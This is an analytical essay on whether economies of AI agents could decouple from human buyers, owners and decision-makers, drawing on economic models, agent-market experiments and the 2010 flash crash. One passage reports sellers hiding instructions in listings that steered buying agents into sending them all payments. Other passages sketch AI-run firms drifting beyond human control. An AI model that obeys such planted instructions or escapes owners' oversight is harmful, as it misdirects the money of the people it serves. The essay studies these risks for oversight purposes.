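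Some researchers think a degree of separation could protect people. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, written mostly at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call the digital markets where AI agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy". They define its permeability as how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. They expect a large and highly permeable sandbox to appear by default. In a fully permeable one, agents would be taking part in the existing economy. High permeability worries them because a crash among trading agents could spread to everyone else, much as automated trading is thought to have caused the sudden fall in US share prices in 2010. They suggest that agents could use their own currency, with some human oversight of exchanges into ordinary money. But they don't want to seal the sandbox completely, since it would be useless if nobody outside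 could trade with it.

The accounts disagree about what a separate currency would do. Tomašev and colleagues think it could contain a crisis, while in Critch's story it is how people lose sight of what the companies are doing. Both could be right, because influence between people and an agent economy can flow in either direction. The economy would be dangerous if it affected people but they couldn't affect it, and a single measure of permeability that combined the two directions could miss this.

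| Account | People as buyers | People as owners | People as decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Firms end up selling only to firms | Algorithm-run funds take over, though people may remain the ultimate shareholders | Programs replace managers |
| Critch | People keep buying cheap goods until late in the story | Boards still exist but lose track of the companies | Lost early, under competitive pressure |
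| Kulveit and colleagues | People's share of spending shrinks; in the worst case they can't afford necessities | Shares or public payments may replace wages for a time | People's say over the economy declines throughout |
| Tomašev and colleagues | People still trade with the sandbox | Agents mostly act for users | Agents move too fast for live oversight, so people must set the rules in advance |

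### How economists have modelled it

In standard economic models, people consume goods and supply labour, while machines are objects that people invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a set of conference slides, treats them alike. People and machines both supply work, and both absorb output to maintain themselves and multiply. People absorb food and housing, for example, and machines absorb electricity and new parts. Total output, after subtracting the inputs that production uses up, divides between them:

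output = what people absorb + what machines absorb

Output also depends on resources in fixed supply, such as land or energy. If machines are not very productive, adding more of them leaves fewer resources for people. If they are more productive, they can add enough output to support more people as well. How resources are divided between people and machines depends on who controls those resources. Machines could gain control within ordinary property law, by being more productive or more patient, or outside it, by outwitting people or using force. Korinek concludes that an economy with only machines is possible.

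This result shows only that such an economy could sustain itself. The slides don't estimate how likely it is. They list trends consistent with it, including a falling labour share and rising prices for what AI needs most, such as programmers and land in Silicon Valley, though each has other possible causes. Korinek takes the risk seriously. Darden School of Business's *The rise of artificially intelligent agents*, an article from the university where he teaches, reports his view that life for most people will become unlivable unless governments act. His proposals include a guaranteed subsistence income and reserving some property rights for people.

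*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of open questions for economists, describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which the shift could start by accident. In the model, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they wear out, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the rest. Prices then fail to steer machines towards the goods that people want. To illustrate how fast this could happen with invented numbers, suppose 99 machines out of 100 each make one replacement before they wear out, while the last is a mutant that, like each of its descendants, makes 1.5 copies on average. After ten generations there would be 99 ordinary machines and 58 mutants, if nothing limited their growth.

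People might also stop trading with AI systems by choice. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) model people and AI agents who divide their spending between their own products and those of other participants. The total amount of money is fixed, so anyone who buys from someone else gets the money back only if others buy from them. With two participants, each buying only from itself is always an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its spending alone. If the AI never buys from people, they never get back the money they spend on its products.

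Even when the AI does buy from people, its products have to be much better than theirs. Suppose it spends all its money with them. If people buy only from one another, they end up with all the money and get a benefit of a from each dollar. If they buy only from the AI, each side ends up with half the money, and people get a benefit of b from each of half as many dollars. Buying from the AI is worthwhile only if

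b ÷ 2 > a

so its products must give people more than twice the benefit per dollar. Cai and colleagues also find that when there are more participants, much more capable agents can end up contributing nothing to the less capable ones.

In the equilibrium where each side buys only from itself, the AI side would have an internal trade share of 100%, and people would be no worse off than if the AI didn't exist. But the model has no land or energy for the two sides to compete over. In Korinek's framework, a separate machine economy can harm people even if they never trade with it, because both need the same scarce resources.

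The distinction between people's consumption and machines' use of resources also matters for taxation. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect AI to erode the two main things that governments tax, labour income and human consumption. In their first stage, people earn less from work but remain the main consumers, so governments can tax consumption. In the second, AI systems produce most value and absorb a growing share of resources, so taxing what people consume may no longer raise enough revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the text that AI models process, considers only the first stage, on the grounds that only the most extreme forecasts predict the second.

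### The same trade in two economies

Payment records could show how much the firms in a group sell to each other, but how much they depend on human buyers is also affected by what they do with their purchases. Suppose AI-run firms sell goods worth 100 in a year, 80 to one another and 20 to households, and buy nothing from outside the group. Their internal trade share is 80%.

In one version, the firms use up all 80 as inputs. A farm sells grain to a mill, the mill sells flour to a bakery, and the bakery sells bread to households. Final demand, meaning purchases for consumption or investment, is then just the 20 that households spend. Each 100 of sales requires 80 of inputs, so the households' 20 requires 16 of inputs, which in turn require 12.8, and so on:

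20 + 16 + 12.8 + 10.24 + … = 20 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 100

Household purchases therefore account for everything the group makes.

In another version, the firms use up only 50 as inputs and spend the other 30 on new machines that they keep. Final demand is now 50, with 20 from households and 30 from the firms' investment. Each 100 of sales requires 50 of inputs, so household purchases account for 20 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 40 of total sales, and the firms' investment accounts for 30 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 60.

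| | The firms use up all 80 | The firms use up 50 and keep 30 as machines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal trade share | 80% | 80% |
| Final demand from households | 20 | 20 |
| Final demand from the firms' own investment | 0 | 30 |
| Output that household purchases account for | 100 | 40 |
| Output that the firms' investment accounts for | 0 | 60 |
| Income after paying for inputs | 20 | 50 |

The calculation assumes that every product needs the same proportion of inputs. Economists make the calculation for a whole country industry by industry, on the same principle.

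The bottom row shows why ownership matters. The firms that keep machines have an income of 50, of which 20 comes from households and 30 from selling machines to one another. If people own the firms, the machines are savings that the owners could later sell or use to make something else. If nobody can claim the machines or the income from them, the 30 is unavailable to people.

These results also depend on how the analyst classifies spending. Suppose the 30 pays for training new AI models. If the analyst treats training as a running cost, inputs are 80 and households account for all of the output. If the analyst treats the models as assets that last for several years, households account for 40. A payment record would show the same 30 either way. Governments face this difficulty too. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *The future of tax policy* that taxing AI well requires distinguishing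 final services from productive investment.

Some investment also only maintains existing capacity. If 12 of the 30 replaces machines that wore out during the year, that 12 is closer to an input than to expansion. Counting it as an input raises inputs to 62, and the output that households account for rises from 40 to 20 ÷ 0.38, or about 53.

The same accounts show that a closed loop of firms can't grow without investment. If a steel company and a robot company use up everything they make each year, they can continue but they can't grow. To grow, they have to end the year with more machines or more steel than they started with, and accountants record that increase as investment. So a group that is growing without human buyers should show a lot of investment, if its books are accurate.

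### Investment that serves people later

A group can put a high share of its output into investment and still be serving people. A company building a bakery spends on ovens for months before it sells any bread. Households buy nothing from it in that period, although the project exists to feed people. Any fast-growing industry looks a little like this, so the investment share for one year can't show whether the investment is for people or for its own sake.

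The table follows the group that keeps machines over ten years, with two possible outcomes. In every column, half of all sales are inputs.

| | Year 1 | Year 10, if the machines mostly make household goods | Year 10, if the machines mostly make more machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household purchases | 20 | 80 | 24 |
| Investment | 30 | 40 | 176 |
| Total sales | 100 | 240 | 400 |
| Share of output that households account for | 40% | 67% | 12% |

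In the last column, households buy 20% more than in year 1, so they are slightly better off if prices haven't changed. The group's sales have quadrupled over the same period. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and nobody looking only at household purchases would notice it.

How long to wait before worrying depends on what the firms are building. If the machines last ten years, a machine from year 1 should have contributed to household goods by year 10, either directly or by making other machines that do. But firms could always say that the benefits are still to come, and sometimes they would be right. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock, where taking less now leaves more to grow. The best tax rate depends on how much people prefer benefits now to benefits later, so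 very patient people might choose to take little for decades. To an observer, this would look much like a group of firms that will never serve anyone. The difference is whether people could still collect the benefits if they changed their minds.

### What to watch over time

To measure dependence on buyers, an analyst could track the share of output that household purchases account for, over at least the working life of the machines. When every product needs the same proportion of inputs, this share equals households' share of final demand, which is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, for the group that keeps machines. As a rough comparison, consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP. A group of machine makers would fall below that for ordinary reasons, so the direction of change is more informative than the level.

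The analyst should also track how much food, housing and energy people can buy. If household spending stays at 20 in the accounts while the price of these goods doubles, people get half as much. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people would lose these goods first.

For ownership, the relevant figure is the share of the firms' income that reaches people through wages, profits or public payments. People's share could fall even if no one took their property. Suppose people own 90% of all companies and spend most of their profits, so their holdings grow by 3% a year. Funds that AI systems run for no human beneficiary own the other 10%, reinvest everything, and grow by 10% a year. After 30 years, people's holdings are worth 2.4 times as much, but their share has fallen to 56%. Current law makes such funds difficult to create because it requires a person or company to be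 responsible for an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a historical parallel, since it lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. Neither figure appears in ordinary accounts, and a company that has drifted from human direction may be unable to supply either.

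Critch's production web story shows why decision-making needs to be tracked separately from the share of output sold to households. The web sells plenty of goods to households for most of its history, so that share could look healthy while boards were losing track of their companies. Household spending can also hide a loss of direction among buyers, because purchases still count as a family's even when its AI agent picked everything.

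## Whether dense clusters point to decoupling or to efficient automation

Suppose an analyst has merged the linked wallets and allowed for industry and location, and still finds a group of AI-run firms with different owners that trade far more with one another than similar human-run firms do. Someone worried about decoupling could explain the group like this:

1. AI-run firms favour one another as trading partners.
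2. People rarely notice what happens in the trade between them.
3. The firms reinvest their gains inside the group.
4. As the group grows, these tendencies get stronger, so it needs people less each year.

Someone who sees ordinary automation could explain the same group differently:

1. Software can deal with machine-readable partners more cheaply than with people.
2. Specialised firms have always traded mostly with other firms.
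3. People still receive what the firms make.

The first premises of the two arguments could both be true, and they would be hard to tell apart using payment records, because a cheap partner and a favoured partner attract the same orders. The arguments conflict over where the gains and the output go, and over whether people could still step in.

### Whether AI systems favour one another

Language models tend to prefer text that a language model wrote. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested this in *AI–AI bias* (2025) with 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person. Five models wrote rival descriptions. For the products, they worked from a list of features taken from the original listing, so both versions had roughly the same facts. The same five models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to put in a literature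 review and which film to buy. They saw every pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made the same choices for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who had written what.

| Item | Writer of the machine version | Models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
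| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

People usually didn't choose the machine-written product listings, so better writing probably doesn't explain why the models did. The gap between the models' and people's choices is much smaller for papers and films, and it disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures come from only six people for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call that part of the study preliminary.

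The models' real preference for machine-written text may be stronger than the table suggests, because some of them tended to pick whichever text came first. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time and otherwise picks the machine-written one 90% of the time. Since each text comes first in half the trials, the model would pick the machine-written one in only 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of them.

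A preference for machine-written text is different from a preference for AI-run sellers. Suppose an agent is choosing between two shops that sell the same lamp at the same price, an AI-run shop with a machine-written listing and a family business that wrote its own. At the GPT-4 rate in the table, the AI-run shop would get 89 sales out of 100. If half of all family shops had a chatbot rewrite their listings, AI-run shops would win about 70 out of 100 on average, and if all of them did, the advantage would disappear. Laurito and colleagues use the term "gate tax" for what a shop would have to pay for a good model to avoid discrimination. This preference therefore supports the decoupling argument only while AI-run firms use machine-written text more than their rivals do.

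The effect would be different if each model favoured its own text. Firms that run on Claude might then trade with each other and avoid firms that run on GPT, and the economy would split into clusters by model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this in the data that Laurito and colleagues published. The measure is simple:

own-model premium = how often models choose their own text over a person's − how often they choose another model's text over a person's

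For products this gives 78.8% − 77.5%, or 1.3 percentage points. It is −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. Żatuchin then shuffled which judge counted as each writer's "own" model, in all 120 possible ways. For the three sets combined, 17 of the 120 gave a premium at least as large as the observed one, so chance could easily have produced it. The test would have detected a true premium of five points 97% of the time, so any own-model preference here is probably small. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The data cover only five models, all from 2024 or earlier.

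Results differ in other settings. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied models that screen job applications. Its abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports that models preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for quality. The self-preference ranged from 68% to 88%, though the researchers have since revised the paper. Żatuchin also lists studies where models favoured the work of related models by 3 to 12 points.

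### Agents that trade with agents

Choosing between two texts is only a small part of buying something. Microsoft's simulation *Magentic Marketplace* covers the whole process, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant, asks questions, receives proposals and pays. The researchers scored each order by what it was worth to the customer:

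benefit = value of the order, if it has everything the customer asked for − price

They set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $16 on average, the right meal for $14 gives a benefit of 32 − 14 = $18. The same meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted gives a benefit of −$14.

With an ordinary text search, agents running the leading commercial models did better than choosing at random among restaurants with the right dishes, and better than always choosing the cheapest of them, a rule that ignored things like seating. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. This supports the claim that software can deal with machine-readable partners with little effort. An agent can easily ask another agent about parking or live music, while a person would have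 to phone each restaurant.

The agents did worse when they had more to choose from. As the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

The buying agents' habit of taking the first proposal matters more for clustering. A shopkeeper who answers messages at lunchtime would lose nearly every sale to a shop whose software answers in a second, even if the buying agent couldn't tell which shop used software. Trade among AI-run firms would therefore rise without any favouritism towards AI. A human-run shop could get the same advantage by installing software that replies quickly. But the simulation had no human sellers, so it can't show how large the effect would be.

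The researchers also had some businesses hide instructions in their descriptions telling customers' agents to choose them. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to these businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. A cluster could therefore form around sellers that manipulate buying agents, which would be neither efficient nor a sign that AI systems prefer to trade with each other.

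In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got $100 to spend. For a week, their Claude agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's chat system, and the employees couldn't intervene or approve anything. The agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

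Every buyer and seller in Project Deal was an agent, so its internal trade share was 100%. Yet almost everything went to a person who had some use for it. The exception was a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, which an agent bought as a gift to itself after the employee it represented said it could spend up to $5 that way. Project Deal is therefore a small, real example of a completely closed trading network that still served people, though it was a one-week event among colleagues, run by a company that sells the agents.

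The experiment gives some support to the premise that people don't notice what happens between agents. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the larger model everyone else had. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer and seller. On average, Opus got $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12.

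Employees mostly missed this. They rated the fairness of each deal on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. But they judged the deals from a list, before any goods changed hands, and mistakes are easier to see once something arrives. One employee found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. If agents sell only data or computing time to other agents, no goods reach a person who could notice such a mistake.

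Neither experiment tests whether AI-run firms would reinvest their gains in each other. Anthropic paid out each employee's balance as a gift card, and the businesses in Microsoft's simulation had nothing to spend their income on. Andon Market doesn't test this either, because it loses money and has no gains to reinvest.

### Whether a cluster would keep growing

The last premise of the decoupling argument is that the process feeds itself. A strong preference for AI-run partners isn't enough for that. To see why, suppose that everyone spends what they earn. AI-run firms spend a fraction b of their money with each other, and everyone else spends a fraction a of theirs with AI-run firms. If AI-run firms make a share x of all sales this year, then

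next year's share = a × (1 − x) + b × x

The share stops changing when

x = a ÷ (a + 1 − b)

With invented values of 5% for a and 40% for b, AI-run firms end up with 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or 7.7%, of all sales. If b is 80%, they end up with 20%. They make all sales only if b reaches 100%, meaning they buy only from each other.

So the argument holds only if b keeps rising as the group grows. This could happen, because a larger group makes more of the things its members need. Ten data companies have to buy their electricity from outside, but a group of ten thousand firms might include a power company. The value of a could rise too. If it doubled to 10% while b stayed at 40%, the group's share would settle at about 14%, but the growth would come from people and human-run firms choosing to buy more from AI-run ones. An analyst who sees a cluster growing should therefore find out which of the two fractions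 is rising.

### Currency dealers

Banks that deal in currencies have long traded mostly with other financial firms. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) surveys this market every three years. Currency trading reached $9.6 trillion a day in April 2025, up 28% from 2022 (BIS, 2025). For spot trades, which exchange one currency for another straight away, BIS breaks the total down by the dealer's customer.

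| Customer | Spot trades per day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another dealer in the survey | $1,181 billion | 40% |
| Another financial firm, such as a smaller bank or a pension fund | $1,632 billion | 55% |
| Everyone else | $145 billion | 5% |

All the companies that import or export goods are in the last row. For each dollar of spot trading with them, financial firms trade more than $19 with each other.

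This is partly because one customer's need can set off a chain of trades. A furniture importer buys €1 million from its bank, which replaces the euros by buying €1 million from a second bank. The second bank buys from a third, the third from a fourth, and the fourth from an exporter. Three of the five trades are between banks, but all five serve the importer and the exporter. Much other currency trading is speculation or protection against price changes, and is less closely tied to anyone's purchases.

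This is good evidence that specialised firms trade mostly with other firms. It also shows that a very high internal share can be stable. According to *The BIS 2025 Triennial Central Bank Survey*, a forum post that reproduces the survey's highlights, trades between dealers made up 46% of the whole currency market in 2025 and 47% in 2022. A warning threshold set at an internal share of 90% would have flagged this market for years.

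The comparison with currency dealers is limited because they don't make anything, so their trades can't show whether goods reach households. People also run the dealers, and central banks watch them. According to BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025*, authorities in 52 jurisdictions collected figures from more than 1,100 dealers. No one collects anything like this from AI-run firms. The dealers' figures also include trades between companies in the same group, which analysts of agent payments try to take out. The currency market is a reason not to panic about a high internal share, but it is little evidence of whether AI-run firms with a similar share would be as well supervised.

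### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automated firms that trade heavily with one another can also do sudden damage. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated one case in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Mother Jones (2010) quotes the main passages and names the investment firm involved as Waddell & Reed. The firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, puts the contracts' value at over $4 billion.

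The program sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Too few investors wanted the contracts, so high-frequency traders bought them and quickly resold them to each other. The regulators called this "hot-potato" trading. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the price fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m.

The program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so the fast traders' dealings with each other made it sell faster. To illustrate with invented volumes, if the market trades 100,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it sells 18,000, although nobody new wants to buy, and it would finish selling in about four minutes instead of eight. In this documented case, trade inside a group reinforced itself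 without any preference for AI or automated partners.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, saying that the large order needed buyers who would hold the contracts for more than a few seconds. He also said that high volume isn't necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity, meaning how easily someone can sell without moving the price. Similarly, a large volume of trade among AI-run firms doesn't show that anyone outside the group wants what they make.

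Chilton also describes the crash disrupting other markets within minutes, though he says there was no single culprit and that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. Everyone could see prices falling, but regulators published their explanation almost five months later. People may therefore notice harm from automated trade at once and still not understand it in time to respond.

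But the 2010 crash wasn't decoupling. An order from a human-run firm started it, and the contracts had to end up with investors outside the circle of fast traders. It was over within minutes, whereas a decoupled group would have to keep going and grow. People also changed the rules afterwards, with the SEC introducing circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. An investor's post, Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), expresses amazement that one sale could cause such chaos and hope that the circuit breakers would prevent a repeat. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders tend to make futures cheaper to trade, so the same dense trading can be useful most of the time and occasionally dangerous.

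### How much a cluster should change anyone's mind

Both readings of a dense cluster have some support, so the remaining question is how much finding a cluster should raise the probability of decoupling. All the numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

Take 1,000 groups of AI-run firms, of which 20, or 2%, are decoupled. A dense cluster shows up in 80% of the decoupled groups and in 30% of the ordinary ones. That makes 16 decoupled groups and 294 ordinary groups with a cluster, so the probability that a group with a cluster is decoupled is

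16 ÷ (16 + 294) = 5.2%

If the analyst then finds a second, independent sign that is ten times as likely in a decoupled group as in an ordinary one, the odds of decoupling rise from 16 : 294 to 160 : 294, and the probability rises to 35%. This sign raises the probability much more than the cluster did, but the group is still more likely to be ordinary than decoupled.

The starting probability matters a lot too.

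| Starting probability | After finding a cluster | After the second sign as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 2% | 5% | 35% |
| 10% | 23% | 75% |

Someone convinced by Critch's production web might start with a 10% probability of decoupling, and someone who thinks owners will always take their profits might start at 0.2%. They could look at the same evidence, reason correctly, and end up at 75% and 5%. Better payment data wouldn't settle their disagreement unless it included signs much stronger than a cluster.

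The figure of 30% for ordinary groups could also be far off. In an industry that works like currency dealing, dense trading might appear in 80% of ordinary groups, and finding a cluster would leave the probability at 2%. If a careful comparison with similar human-run firms cut the false alarms from 30% to 10% of ordinary groups, without missing any more of the decoupled groups, finding a cluster would raise the probability to 14%.

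A dense cluster and many loops in the payment map are not independent signs of decoupling, because ordinary groups that trade densely tend to have loops too. Suppose loops appear in half of the decoupled groups that have a cluster and in a quarter of the ordinary groups that do. Loops are then only twice as likely under decoupling, so finding them raises the probability of decoupling from 5% to about 10%. A useful second sign would have to come from a source other than the payment map.

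### Signs that separate the two readings

The best candidate measures test the points on which the arguments for decoupling and efficient automation differ. If people still receive the output, deliveries to households should keep pace with the cluster's total output over the long run. The internal trade share can't show this, because firms that use up their purchases can have the same share as firms that keep them as new machines. If AI systems control the reinvestment, the owners would have trouble taking money out.

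These two signs overlap. When a group puts more of its output into new machines, the share that goes to households necessarily shrinks, so counting each as a separate tenfold sign would count much of the same evidence twice. Whether people can still stop the trade is closer to independent, because an analyst learns it by trying to stop the trade, not from the accounts. In Project Deal, employees had no power over any single deal, but Anthropic could have closed the market at any time. A supervisor should therefore test whether an order to stop works, which is separate from whether people approve each transaction.

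Whether trade continues after subsidies end is a harder sign to interpret. Trade that disappears when free settlement ends or investors' money runs out was probably neither decoupled nor efficient. The drop in x402 payments after Coinbase began charging fees may be an example. Trade that survives could be a healthy business or a group that no longer needs outside money. An analyst can tell which only by also knowing what is happening to sales outside the group.

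| Sign | If the group is decoupling | If it is efficient automation | What could mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries to households, relative to total output | Keep falling for longer than the group's machines last | Hold steady, or dip during a building phase and then recover | The group may sell through human-run shops, so its goods reach households without any direct sale |
| Reinvestment under AI control | AI systems decide how to spend the gains, and owners can't get the money out | Owners approve the spending, or can withdraw the money when they ask | Owners may leave their money in because returns are good |
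| People's ability to stop the trade | An order to stop fails, or nobody has the skill or access to carry it out | The trade stops, at some cost and delay | Owners may have a legal right to stop it that no one has ever tried to use |
| Persistence when subsidies end | Trade continues even as sales to people shrink | Trade continues as long as customers' payments cover the costs | A hidden backer, such as a parent company, may still be paying |
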